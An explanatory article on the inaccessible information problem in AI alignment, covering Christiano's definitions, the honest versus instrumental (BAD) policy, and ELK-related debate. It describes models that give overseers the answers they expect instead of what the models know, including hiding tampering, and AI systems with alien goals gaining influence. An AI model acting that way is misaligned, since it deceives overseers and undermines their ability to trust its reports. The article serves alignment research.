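# The inaccessible information problem in training AI systems

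## What inaccessible information is

The inaccessible information problem is that an AI model trained to predict things people can check may also acquire information they cannot check, and developers have no direct way to reward the model during training for reporting that information truthfully. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend), named the problem in June 2020.

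Christiano's opening example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The predictions are easy to check against what she actually says. If they are very good, the model may well contain a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts and use it for every prediction, because her thoughts cause her words. But the model may still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?", since it has only ever produced predictions of her next sentence. Someone who wants to know her thoughts has to ask the model what Alice would say if, for example, a friend apologised or her boss left the room, and then guess her thoughts from the answers.

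Here, a model "knows" something if it holds the information in a form that its own computation uses. The problem does not depend on whether the model also has any experience or understanding.

### Why only scored answers shape a model

A neural network is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, people collect examples: an input $x$ (the conversation so far) and the correct output $y$ (what Alice in fact said next). They run the network on $x$ and compute a *loss*, a number that is small when the output is close to $y$ and large when it is far off. With weights $\theta$ and $N$ examples, the average loss is

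$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$ and $\ell$ measures the error. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers $L$. The training program makes that change, then repeats the step, often millions of times.

The loss has no term for the question about Alice's thoughts. Training will still change how the network would answer that question, because the same weights produce every output. But neither a true answer nor a false one would affect the loss, so the loss doesn't push the network towards the true one.

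The obvious fix is to add the question to the training set, but the trainers need a $y$ for that. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) describes a case where they have none. In a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics, people record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts future positions very accurately. The network has presumably found the laws of gravity in some sense, but nobody can read them off its weights, so the trainers also ask it for a plain-language account of what moves the planets. They can score the predictions against the planets' observed positions, but they don't have the laws of gravity to score the account against, so they score it on whether it is short and plausible. That trains the network to write short, plausible accounts, and it leaves room for what Christiano calls the instrumental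 policy, which is to answer with whatever will score best.

Flint's "presumably" is open to question. A commenter on the piece pointed out that people in ancient times could predict the positions of stars without Newton's laws, so a network might do the same for planets. The point seems right, and it applies well beyond astronomy. Accurate prediction is evidence that a model has the underlying fact, and the evidence gets stronger as the predictions cover more varied conditions. But a model can sometimes predict well from surface regularities.

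Flint also describes the difficulty more generally, treating machine learning as a search in which developers choose a wide range of candidate programs, set up a procedure to evaluate them, and look for one that ranks highly. This works because recognising a good answer is often much easier than designing a program that finds it. For example, nobody knows how to write a cat-and-dog classifier from first principles, but anyone can label the photographs. Nobody can supply such labels for Alice's thoughts, or for gravity in a world without Newton.

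### The definition

Christiano defined accessible information by two mechanisms.

First, a fact is accessible if people can check it directly, given other information that is already accessible. For example, people can check what Alice will do. They can also use a randomized experiment to check, up to some statistical error, what she would do under conditions that an experimenter can create. They can't directly check what she would have done under conditions that nobody can create.

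The second is transfer. If the simplest model that provides some accessible information $X$ also provides some other information $Y$, then $Y$ counts as accessible too. The idea is that the simplest program for one job is unlikely to do only that job. If the simplest way to predict the next day were a fully accurate physical simulation, the simulation might work just as well when left running for a year. Without the word "simplest", every fact would count as accessible, because a programmer could paste any fact into a model that predicts Alice's words and have the model print it. Asking for the simplest model excludes such pasting and roughly approximates the model that training would actually find.

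Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms, and everything outside that set is inaccessible. "Closed" means that applying either mechanism to members of the set yields only members of the set. The set can be built by starting with what people can check unaided, then repeatedly adding whatever they can check with the help of what is already there and whatever transfers from it, until there is nothing new to add. Requiring the smallest set rules out the set of all facts, which is also closed but would leave nothing inaccessible. It also excludes claims that can be checked only against each other. If a company's ledger can be tested only against its invoices, and the invoices only against the ledger, neither is accessible until somebody finds an independent way to check one of them.

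This definition does not mention what a model knows, so a fact that no model has picked up is still inaccessible if neither mechanism reaches it. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, written in a training programme for alignment researchers under Evan Hubinger's mentorship, uses the term more loosely, for anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. This looser usage picks out the cases that cause trouble. The 2020 definition is wider, and one can apply it without first working out what is happening inside a network.

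Christiano argues that a model's ability to predict Alice's words need not transfer to describing her thoughts, even though the model already represents them. Predicting her words may take almost all the work that describing her thoughts would take, but describing them also requires extra machinery, a "last mile", to turn the internal representation into words a person can understand. That machinery makes the model more complex without improving its predictions, so the simplest predictor will lack it.

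People have the same trouble with their own intuitions. An experienced programmer may be sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence to offer beyond having been right about such things before. The judgment rests on years of detail that the programmer can use but cannot spell out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later posed the research problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot see it for themselves.

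### Pairs of questions

Christiano gave ten pairs of questions to show the difference between accessible and inaccessible information. The first question in each pair has an answer people can check, and the second is usually the one they care about.

A model can learn to predict the figures on a customer's financial statement, since a new statement arrives every month. How much money the customer really has is a different question, which depends on who effectively controls the account and what would happen if the customer tried to spend the money. The figures normally match the real amount, but a forged statement would look the same as a genuine one.

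A similar pair of facts is what a computer's screen shows and whether somebody has broken into the computer. The user can check the screen, but it is a poor guide to whether there has been a break-in, because an intruder with any skill will keep it looking normal to avoid being noticed.

A third pair is whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. Trainers can record whether a listener accepted an argument, and a model can learn to predict that. Any training scheme that scores arguments by a human judge's verdict rewards them for being convincing, even if its designers want them to be correct.

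Christiano was least sure about the pair of what will happen tomorrow and what will happen in a year. Nobody can wait a year for each of many training examples, so long-range forecasts are accessible only if short-range forecasting transfers to them. Christiano called this transfer "kind of dicey" and left the question open. Rohin Shah (2020), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research in the field, explained transfer with the similar case of a model that learns to predict the next day and then turns out to predict the next month. Shah also saw a version of transfer in human thinking. Anyone who would settle hard questions by "what a human would say after thinking for a long time" assumes that human reasoning, which people have tested over hours and days, stays sound over much longer periods. Shah thought the whole idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about".

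In the simplest of the ten pairs, the first question is whether a machine will break tomorrow, and the second is whether a component has damage that is hard to observe. Suppose a factory trains a model on the vibration, heat and noise of its machines. The factory can score the model's predictions every day, because by evening each machine has either broken or kept running. If a crack inside a bearing tends to come before a breakdown, a model that tracks signs of cracking will predict breakdowns better, so training will encourage the model to track them. But no one has scored an answer about the crack, so the model could have all the information needed to say "this bearing is damaged" without having been trained to say it.

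An engineer could stop the line and cut the bearing open. Christiano acknowledged that checkability is a matter of degree, but for simplicity the 2020 definition counts information as accessible if people can test it even once during training. By that rule, the damage in a bearing is accessible if the factory is willing to sacrifice that bearing. For all the other bearings, the engineers must hope for transfer, which means training the model on the few they have opened and trusting its answers about the rest. The definition is lenient, since a single test is far too little to train a model on.

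### Whether anyone can trust a transferred answer

A commenter objected to the second mechanism soon after the essay appeared. The simplest model that gets the checkable answers right might be one that tells its trainers what they want to hear. Its answers to uncheckable questions could then be false or misleading, so the commenter asked why they should be called accessible.

Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts. If a model trained on other things goes on to report that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, that does not make the weight of Neptune accessible. It becomes accessible if the model reports the true weight, or at least if its answers give real evidence about the weight. Christiano then sketched a version that was, by his own account, more formal but less correct. Treat each question as a function $f$ that takes a possible world and returns the answer in that world, so that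 one such function gives Neptune's weight in any world. Let $w_0$ be the real world. A function $f^*$ is accessible in either of two cases:

- people can check a claimed value of $f^*(w_0)$, with the help of oracles (sources of guaranteed answers) for other accessible functions;
- there is a way $R$ of encoding functions as inputs, and some input $r^*$, such that the simplest function that maps $R(f)$ to $f(w_0)$ for every accessible $f$ also maps $r^*$ to $f^*(w_0)$.

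In the second case, the "simplest function" represents the trained model, $R(f)$ is a question asked of it, and $r^*$ is whatever prompt elicits the extra answer.

Taken literally, the sketch counts too much information as accessible. Suppose the bearing is cracked, so the answer to "is it damaged?" is yes. We can then choose $r^*$ to be the encoding of an unrelated checkable question whose answer is also yes. The model maps $r^*$ to "yes", which matches, so the damage counts as accessible even though the model's output has nothing to do with the bearing. Preventing this would require the answer to $r^*$ to vary with the state of the bearing across possible worlds, which is close to Christiano's informal remark that the answers should be real evidence.

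A follow-up comment accepted that correct transfer was the right thing to define, but asked what use it would be. Someone who cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect has to suspect every transferred answer, so in that sense even the correct ones remain inaccessible. This objection leaves the definition intact but limits its use, because the definition provides no test for whether a particular fact is accessible. Whether hidden damage is accessible by transfer, for example, depends on which model is simplest and whether its answers are true, and the trainers may be unable to find out either.

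### Facts that are expensive and questions with no single answer

Another commenter thought the Alice example conflated information that is hard to get with questions that have no unique answer. If it is impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, the commenter argued, then "what Alice is really thinking" is very probably a loose human abstraction that does not refer to one definite thing. In the commenter's view, people should then want a model that finds a relevant and useful description of her, rather than the true one.

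The distinction is sound, and it matters for training. A fact that is too expensive to check still has a correct $y$. If a question has no unique answer, even a trainer with unlimited money and perfect instruments would have no $y$ to write down, and "report it truthfully" would not be a clear instruction. However, the commenter's inference holds only for the strongest kind of impossibility. In the 2020 sense, a fact is "inaccessible" if people cannot check it during training and it does not transfer, and many definite facts fit that description.

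There are also facts for which people have no concept. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of Alice coughing because of exotic nanobots, in a world where nobody has the idea of a nanobot. A model might represent the cause accurately and still answer "Alice is sick", because that is the closest description its listeners would understand. Alignment researchers call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's concepts do not match human ones. A commenter on that piece observed that examples are awkward to give, since anyone who can name the missing fact already has the concept for it. Hidden damage in a component has neither complication, because the bearing is either cracked or not and engineers have a word for the damage.

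## Why training can favor the expected answer over the known one

Suppose the factory's model has the information to tell whether a certain bearing is damaged. The factory asks it, and nobody will open the bearing to check the answer. Christiano (2020) considers what sort of answer training will produce in this situation by comparing three models that have the same knowledge but use it differently.

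### M, M* and BAD

Christiano calls the starting model $M$. It outputs estimates of accessible facts only, such as whether a machine will break tomorrow, and bases them on everything it has learned.

The factory would prefer a related model, $M^*$, which uses all of $M$'s machinery and also puts the hidden facts into words. This extra step is the "last mile" from the Alice example, and it makes $M^*$ more complex than $M$. Training that favors simple models will therefore produce $M$ unless the loss penalizes $M$ relative to $M^*$.

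The developers can easily arrange such a penalty. $M$ has no mechanism for describing cracks or for making up a believable description, so its answers about the bearing will be obviously useless. The developers can train for correct answers to the questions they can check, and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. $M$ can't give plausible answers, so training will move away from it.

The trouble is that $M^*$ is not the only model that passes. Write $L(x, y)$ for the loss on a single answer $y$ to a question $x$. The trainers have to compute this number in order to train on it, so it is accessible by definition, even when the fact that $x$ asks about is not. A model that understands enough about the world can predict how the trainers will score the answer "sound", much as it predicts breakdowns. Christiano's third model, which he named BAD, outputs whichever answer has the best predicted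 score:

$$\text{BAD}(x) = \arg\min_{y}\, \hat{L}(x, y)$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is $M$'s prediction of the loss, and "arg min" means the answer $y$ for which that prediction is lowest. In effect, BAD answers the question "Which answer will the trainers score best?" instead of "Is this bearing damaged?" $M^*$ follows what Christiano calls the intended policy, answering with what the model itself takes to be true, while BAD follows the instrumental policy.

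If the predictions of the loss are exact, BAD can't do worse than $M^*$ on any question:

$$L(x, \text{BAD}(x)) = \min_{y} L(x, y) \le L(x, M^*(x))$$

This inequality holds however the loss is designed, because a new design only changes which answer has the lowest loss. When trainers can check the truth, the true answer has the lowest loss, so BAD gives it.

The inequality depends on good predictions. A weak model that understands little about its own training will often mispredict what the trainers will reward, and BAD may then score worse than $M^*$, which doesn't need to know anything about the scoring. Christiano expects $M^*$ to lose this advantage by the time models are about as capable as people. He mentions some complications: trainers can compare many answers for consistency, long answers leave a huge number of possibilities to search, and people are not very good at lying. He still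 thinks the basic idea is solid, because whether an answer will pass a check is accessible information.

BAD needs no long-term plan and no goal beyond a good score. In the discussion under his post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano predicted that simple forms of the instrumental policy would appear much earlier than deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. A deceptively aligned model has to reason from that later goal back to its present answer, while a model following the instrumental policy only has to predict human evaluations and act on the prediction.

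Imitating human answers is a different policy from telling people the truth, because people can be mistaken or manipulated. Christiano gave an example in reply to a commenter on *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), who had argued that any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer because people set up the whole process. In the example, a model reports that nobody entered a data centre, although according to its own picture of events somebody entered, took control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and altered them to leave no trace. A person who trusted the logs would also say that nobody entered. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but the two policies clearly differ in this case.

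### What "favor" can mean

People who say that training favors silence about hidden facts, or favors the expected answer, could have any of these situations in mind:

- Reporting earns nothing. No scored question asks about the hidden fact, as with Alice's thoughts.
- Honest and instrumental answers tie. Some scored questions do ask about such facts, but the evaluator's labels are all correct, so $M^*$ and BAD give the same answers and get the same loss.
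- Honest answers lose marks. Some labels are wrong in a way the model can predict, so BAD matches them and $M^*$ does not.

The loss penalizes honesty only when honest answers score worse. If they score the same as the alternative, or if reporting doesn't improve the score, a model could still turn out honest, but not because of the scores. "Silence" also describes $M$ better than it describes BAD, which answers every question fluently and so makes the problem harder to notice.

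### A worked example

Suppose a factory takes apart 1,000 used bearings, and its inspectors label each one "damaged" or "sound". A model must classify each bearing from its vibration recordings. For simplicity, assume the model internally represents the condition of all 1,000 correctly. The inspectors label 980 correctly. The other 20 have a crack under the metal cage that holds the balls in place, where the inspectors never look, so the inspectors label them "sound".

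| Bearings | Inspectors' label | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 labeled correctly | true condition | true condition (marked right) | true condition (marked right) |
| 20 with a crack under the cage | "sound" | "damaged" (marked wrong) | "sound" (marked right) |
| Score on all 1,000 | | 98% | 100% |
| A new bearing with a crack no inspector can find | none | "damaged" | "sound" |

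The intended policy is penalized on exactly the 20 bearings where the inspectors could learn something from its answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make the answer "damaged" less likely for similar bearings.

The result depends on the errors being predictable. If the inspectors had ticked the wrong box on 20 random bearings, no policy could predict which ones, and both policies would score 98%. Christiano makes a similar point with the example of a person who glances into a room to count the chairs and misses one hidden behind something else. Reviewers who watch a video of the room miss it too, and confirm the wrong count. The wrong label gives BAD an advantage only if the model has registered the hidden chair and can predict that people will overlook it.

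Predictable errors also add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the learning process starts with a preference for the intended policy worth 5,000 bits, where each bit doubles the odds in its favor, and that each predictable wrong label reduces that preference by 5 bits relative to the instrumental policy. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the intended policy loses 0.1 bits per question on average, so the preference is gone after 50,000 questions. The pattern is general because the initial preference is fixed while the penalty grows with the data. Christiano concluded that a developer who keeps collecting data with occasional mistakes, and takes no special measures against them, will end up with the instrumental policy however strong the initial preference was.

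If the inspectors then remove the cages, look again and correct the 20 labels, both policies score 100%. Christiano and colleagues largely set labeling errors aside in their 2021 report because even flawless labels leave two policies with identical loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved one theorem for learnable mistakes and another for perfect feedback.

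Learning processes systematically favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this inductive bias, and it could settle a tie the same way every time. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the outcome of a tie to "inscrutable AI reasons" or a coin flip. The coin flip is a little misleading because it suggests that the outcome is random.

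The last row of the table shows why it matters which policy training produces. Some cracks are too fine for any inspector to find, even with the bearing taken apart. The intended policy answers "damaged", and the instrumental policy answers "sound", because that is what an inspector would write. Both policies scored perfectly on the 1,000 training bearings, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Inspecting the new bearing doesn't help either, because the inspectors will find nothing wrong and will probably conclude that "damaged" was the mistake. If they then add their verdict to the training set, it will be a wrong label that the instrumental policy predicts, and training will penalize the intended policy for answering honestly.

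### Whether the instrumental policy is simpler

With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which policy the learning process favors, and Christiano's main worry is that it favors BAD because BAD is simpler. Both policies contain the same model of the world. If that model is good enough, it already covers the people who write the labels and the process that turns their judgments into training data. BAD then needs only a pointer to the part of the model that predicts what goes into the training set. $M^*$ needs rules for translating the model's internal concepts into ordinary language, and word meanings involve a lot of detail that does not compress well.

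Christiano illustrates this with hypothetical figures in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The world model takes a trillion bits to specify. Given the world model, the intended policy takes another 10,000 bits, while the instrumental policy takes only another 1,000. If each extra bit halves a policy's prior probability, the instrumental policy is $2^{9{,}000}$ times as likely before training. The complete models differ in length by less than one part in a hundred million, but this doesn't shrink the advantage, because the trillion bits they share cancel out. If the labels are perfect, no amount of data will close the gap, because the two policies agree on every training example.

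A commenter on that post objected to the idea of training "spending bits", since the phrase makes sense for a search that draws whole programs at random and keeps those that fit, but neural networks are trained in small steps. The objection is fair with regard to the numbers, because the bit counts are a stand-in for whatever makes one solution easier for training to reach than another, and training's real preference may not track description length closely.

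The simplicity argument has a gap even if we accept its premises. Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the problem with Christiano, examines it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He compares two models that share a world model $W$ and a procedure for deducing further statements from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest version, $f_+$, converts the question into the model's internal language, looks up the answer and converts it back. The mimicking version, $f_-$, searches the deduced statements for one of the form "the human answers this question with $a$" and outputs $a$. It can treat the question as a string of characters without representing its meaning.

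Taken alone, $f_+$ needs far more bits than $f_-$. But what counts is how many extra bits each needs once the world model is in place. Writing $K(f \mid W)$ for that number, the instrumental policy is simpler only if

$$K(f_- \mid W) < K(f_+ \mid W)$$

A world model that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language, because it has to predict how people use it. If $f_+$ can reuse that information, its disadvantage may disappear. Hubinger thought this "very plausibly" happens. Even then, the honest $f_+$ would only be on equal terms with the alternative, and something else would have to make training favor it.

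Hubinger also described cases in which the reuse fails. The world model might represent people at the level of individual neurons, with no separate component for word meanings that $f_+$ could borrow. Or it might contain a convenient component for how people connect words to the world, including their mistakes, and the simplest way to use it would be to copy it whole. In the bearing example, "damaged" would then mean "what an inspector would call damaged", and the supposedly honest model would repeat the inspectors' errors. Because of such cases, Hubinger then treated the simplicity of mimicry as an assumption worth planning for.

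There is a second route to the same worry, and it doesn't require the model to have any other reason to predict people. Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) starts from an ontology mismatch, in which the AI must translate its own description of the world into the human's before it can answer. It could do so directly, through a map from its own states to human ones. Or it could take an indirect route:

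1. Use its own world model to predict what the sensors will show.
2. Work out what a human would infer from those sensor readings.
3. Answer on the basis of that inference.

The direct map might be complicated. The indirect route needs only the human's assumptions about how the world usually behaves and how it produces sensor readings, which may be simpler to specify. Both give the right answer when the readings are reliable. If somebody has hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room, the direct map gives "no cat" and the indirect route gives "cat".

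Christiano wrote that this argument "feels kind of shaky". The direct map might be simple. Even if it isn't, it might reduce what the model has to store, since a model with its own description of the world and a map to the human's can recover most of the human description without storing it separately. So both arguments that BAD is simpler depend on unsettled facts about how a network represents people and their concepts. The possibility is serious enough to plan for, but nobody has derived it from how networks learn.

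### What each policy costs to run

Christiano's 2020 essay offers a counterpoint based on the difference between how long a program is and how long it takes to run. BAD seems to do unnecessary work, because it figures out what is true and then uses that to choose what to say. Just reporting the truth would take slightly less computation, as long as honest reporting already earns the best possible score. A learning process that preferred fast programs to short ones might therefore settle on $M^*$. Christiano didn't see how to exploit this directly, because the preference for simple models seems important to how well machine learning works. Replacing it with a preference for fast models would probably make the AI less capable than its competitors.

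BAD probably doesn't have to figure out the truth first, either. An inspector's verdict depends on what the inspector can see, so one can predict it without knowing what is under the cage. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later ran a contest for ways to train models to report what they know. Many objections in its *ELK prize results* start from a case in which simulating the human is much simpler and much faster than translating the model's knowledge honestly. The center chose such cases as hard tests for the contest entries, so they aren't evidence that real networks work this way, but they do show that the saving Christiano hoped for isn't guaranteed.

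In the factory, BAD doesn't need extra computation to find the truth either, because the model already tracks cracks and both $M^*$ and BAD can use the result. They differ in the last step, where $M^*$ has to put the crack into words and BAD has to predict the inspector. It is hard to say in general which takes less computation.

A commenter on the 2020 essay raised another objection to the counterpoint. There are many true things to say in response to a question, so a model told to answer honestly still has to choose which of them to state, how precisely, and with what explanation and caveats. On this view, both policies find out what is true and then choose what to say. BAD chooses what will satisfy the trainer, while $M^*$ chooses among the honest statements by what is relevant and useful. The commenter guessed that $M^*$ would usually be faster because it has fewer candidates to search,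 but thought that both would have to compute some version of what the trainer wants to hear.

The commenter made an exception for questions whose answer format the trainers can fix in advance, such as "Is this bearing damaged, yes or no?" For these questions, the computation argument keeps whatever force it has. But to answer a request such as "Tell us what is wrong with this machine", an honest model needs a fairly good representation of its audience, so it will already have much of BAD's machinery.

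### One truth, many wordings

Wording causes a problem even when every label is correct. In 2021 another commenter pointed out to Christiano that many different strings of text can give the same correct answer. A model trained to reproduce human answers has to pick the string that a particular human would use, which requires a fairly good understanding of how that human thinks.

Suppose the inspectors write short comments instead of fixed labels. For a damaged bearing they write "cracked", "worn out", "replace" or "scrap", each about equally often, depending on who is on shift. A policy that detects the damage but has no information about the inspectors' habits can do no better than give each comment a probability of one quarter. The usual loss for text is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave the actual words, so this policy's loss is 2 bits per damaged bearing.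 A policy that predicts the inspectors exactly has zero loss. The honest policy can therefore have a higher loss even when every label is correct, so correct labels alone don't guarantee the tie in the worked example.

An honest model could also learn the inspectors' vocabulary, such as the night shift's use of "scrap", and still reach a different verdict from the night shift on a bearing. The loss on wording therefore doesn't force a model to adopt the inspectors' mistaken beliefs, but it does reward building a detailed picture of the inspectors. According to the simplicity argument, BAD requires little more once that picture exists.

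Christiano agreed that trainers would have to "do something clever" to make the intended policy plausibly optimal. He suggested that they stop asking for imitation and correct the model only when one of two answers is unambiguously worse. Two phrasings of the same truth would then count as equally good. He added that this still had a lot of problems.

### The case that honesty might generalize

In 2021 Christiano also described the plan that many machine learning researchers would try first, which he called the naive training strategy. Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money, while also training it to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They want the AI to tell them everything it knows. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger and its reason for expecting one, such as a month of meetings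 between executives of the two companies.

The hope is that answering honestly is natural for the AI to learn. There may be a simple way to translate its picture of the world into language. Because the same translation applies to every question, one that does well on the questions people can check would also work on the others. After seven years of talking with machine learning researchers about alignment, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected something like this to work, but many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. Christiano said he differed from these skeptics mainly in wanting to find the simplest case in which the strategy fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

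Christiano worried for the reasons already described, predictable errors in the data and the ease of reusing machinery that predicts people. Still, he found it more plausible that honest reporting would carry over to new questions than that good decision-making would, because there is a single intended way to translate a model's picture of the world into a human one, while no single rule covers every good decision.

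*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a test involving a language model that has learned to predict text in both English and French, and trainers who know only English. With a dictionary and a grammar book, the trainers can score the model's answers about French grammar and the literal meanings of words, but not its answers about tone, such as whether an author sounds angry or sad. The test is whether a model rewarded for correct answers about grammar and literal meaning will also answer truthfully about tone, which bilingual speakers could check.

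Christiano guessed that training on grammar and meaning alone would not be enough, and suggested that the trainers also score answers about tone for plausibility. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", the trainers can tell that this is the wrong kind of answer without knowing French. They can also ask about the same phrase in several contexts and mark down contradictions. Christiano argued that with enough checks, only a few policies would pass them all, and answering truthfully might be the easiest of these to learn.

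A skeptical commenter replied that many policies would survive the checks. A completely honest model would pass, but so would a coherent one that is often inaccurate, along with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Christiano answered that staying coherent under any investigation takes a lot of work and basically requires a model to understand what the terms mean to people. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out BAD, which understands the terms equally well and uses that understanding to predict which answers people will accept. More checks are most useful against models that are merely confused. The commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

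A positive result in French would also be easier to get than one on questions that no human can answer, which is the result that matters most. People have written many honest explanations of French sentences and not much fluent nonsense about them, so a language model tends to explain them honestly from the start. Christiano expected this advantage to disappear on questions that no human can answer, because the training text contains no honest answers to them. He suggested trying the experiment on a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft and explains the game to a human, with no human writing about StarCraft in its training data.

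In the discussion below the proposal, Christiano considered whether a model would more easily learn to report its beliefs honestly or to predict how people will evaluate its answers and act on that prediction. He was unsure, and thought it might depend on the details of what predicting the evaluations requires. He agreed with another commenter that as models became more capable, training would eventually favor the alternatives over honest reporting, and in his research at the time he was trying to remove the reasons for this.

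## How hidden information could put humans at a disadvantage

A factory that never gets its model to report cracked bearings will have some breakdowns it could have avoided, but that alone doesn't endanger anyone outside the factory. In the second half of his 2020 essay, Christiano argues that hidden information could become dangerous once many AI systems compete for money, technology and power.

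### Strategy-stealing

The argument starts from what Christiano calls *strategy-stealing*, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. Suppose an AI has a goal that is no use to people, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and a plan $A$ for gaining the resources to achieve it. Strategy-stealing works if, for every such plan, there is a plan $A^*$ that helps people get what they want over the long term without putting them at a competitive disadvantage in the meantime. $A^*$ might involve the same factories and investments as $A$, but leave the proceeds under human control. Christiano calls these proceeds "flexible influence", because people can decide later what to use them for.

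If people can always find and follow such a plan, they should keep roughly the share of resources they start with. Let $H_t$ be the resources of people whose AI serves them after $t$ years, and $U_t$ the resources of AI systems with other goals. If these multiply by $g_H$ and $g_U$ each year, then

$$\frac{H_t}{U_t} = \frac{H_0}{U_0}\left(\frac{g_H}{g_U}\right)^t$$

Strategy-stealing makes $g_H$ equal to $g_U$, so the ratio never changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that people start with 99 times as much as the other systems. The two sides are level after about 48 years if $g_U$ is 10% larger than $g_H$, and after about 11 years if it is 50% larger.

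A commenter objected that an AI with a fixed final goal isn't trying to acquire influence for its own sake, so people can't literally reuse the procedure that produced its plan. Christiano agreed, and said that what the assumption really requires is a way to turn a good plan for shaping the distant future into one that gains people flexible influence. He was interested in how that could fail. For example, an AI might threaten to kill people, who can't make an equal threat in return because the AI is less fragile.

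That failure could happen even if people knew everything the AI knew, but the 2020 essay adds one that comes from hidden information. Even if $A^*$ exists, people have to recognize it. Suppose "$A$ leads to lots of paperclips" is accessible while "$A^*$ leads to human flourishing" is inaccessible. Then training can produce an AI that reliably picks plans like $A$, but not one that reliably picks plans like $A^*$. People would have to make sure that nobody acts on the accessible information, or find a way to get the inaccessible information.

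A natural response is to put off the question of flourishing and ask the AI only for flexible influence. Christiano had proposed something like this before 2020. A critic replied that people make mistakes about which resources are valuable, so an AI that defers to its user's judgment will copy those mistakes, and a competitor can exploit them. Christiano answered that the AI should follow the preferences its user would have after reflection, which would value resources correctly. When the critic raised the objection again in a comment on the 2020 essay, Christiano accepted that these preferences may themselves be inaccessible, because they depend on how good the user's situation really is. Judging that requires knowing which technologies will matter, what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating the user or their surroundings.

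Christiano thinks inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when people care about it, using it gives a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use it to acquire influence.

### Whether people care about facts they cannot check

People who cared only about checkable outcomes could tell an AI to pursue those outcomes. For example, if life expectancy were accessible, someone who wanted a long life could ask the AI which actions would lead to the longest life, and then take those actions.

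Christiano argues that people care about many things they can't check directly. They want others to be happy, not just to smile on camera. They care about events too far away in space or time to inspect. They also want to reach the correct moral conclusions, but they can only check whether they believe they have.

People often rely on stand-ins they can check, such as a financial statement for the money in an account. A stand-in works as long as nothing interferes with the link between it and the real thing. Christiano worried that when a lot happens out of sight, somebody or something may systematically distort the visible indicators. He doubted that stand-ins would be good enough over the long term, but he wasn't sure how bad the problem would be or how soon it would appear.

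Of the three conditions, this one is the easiest to accept, since hardly anyone would trade real savings for a forged statement. But people can care about a fact without wanting an AI to reveal it. One commenter would like a model to predict when they will need medical supplies, but would "far prefer" that nobody could query the model for their thoughts. Even if researchers find a way to extract hidden information, some people will have good reasons to oppose using it.

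### What a competitor gains from hidden facts

To show why hidden facts matter in competition, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, which means trying two versions of something on randomly chosen groups and keeping the one with the better numbers. If the company used only metrics that are easy to check, Christiano argues, it would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would exhaust its customers' goodwill. It would make no research progress, lose the ability to hire, and get into trouble with regulators. This company would lose to ordinary ones, and he fears that people who rely on checkable measures will likewise lose to AI systems that also take into account what is hard to check.

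An action can bring a visible gain while causing hidden harm. A factory could raise its daily output by running its machines faster while cracks spread through the bearings. A company can leak critical information or alienate an important ally and still report a good quarter. Rivals can make this worse by offering deals with concealed drawbacks. Business is a relatively favorable case because societies work hard to make companies' affairs measurable, but somebody still has to judge what a patent or a relationship is worth. Christiano expects hidden information to matter more in biology, cybersecurity, finance and social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access).

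People who own an AI could still make some use of hidden facts. An AI trained to raise the figure on a bank statement can use everything it has learned, whether or not it can put that into words. But it uses those facts to raise the figure, which it could also do by borrowing heavily or altering the statement. Training cannot aim the AI at a goal that is itself hidden, such as being in a good position next year.

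The A/B-test example also exaggerates how much people would miss. Real managers combine measurements with judgment, and would presumably still do so with AI advisers. Some of the company's losses would become measurable in time, for instance when it couldn't fill a vacancy or had to pay a fine, and its managers could learn from them. The example makes it plausible that relying only on checkable measures puts a company at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how long the losses stay hidden and how much a rival gains in that time.

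A commenter thought part of the problem was fairly easy, because there is a formal way to say what a resource is. Money and good health help with almost any goal, so one can measure a person's position by how well that person could achieve a wide range of goals. The commenter called this "average optimal value". It can be written as

$$\text{AOV}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

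where $s$ is the person's situation, $R$ is a goal drawn at random from a mixture of goals $\mathcal{D}$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is how well the person could do at $R$ by acting as effectively as possible from $s$. Someone in a good position to paint houses blue is probably also in a good position to pursue what they actually value. An AI that really raised this average would therefore be quite helpful, and nobody would have to specify human values first.

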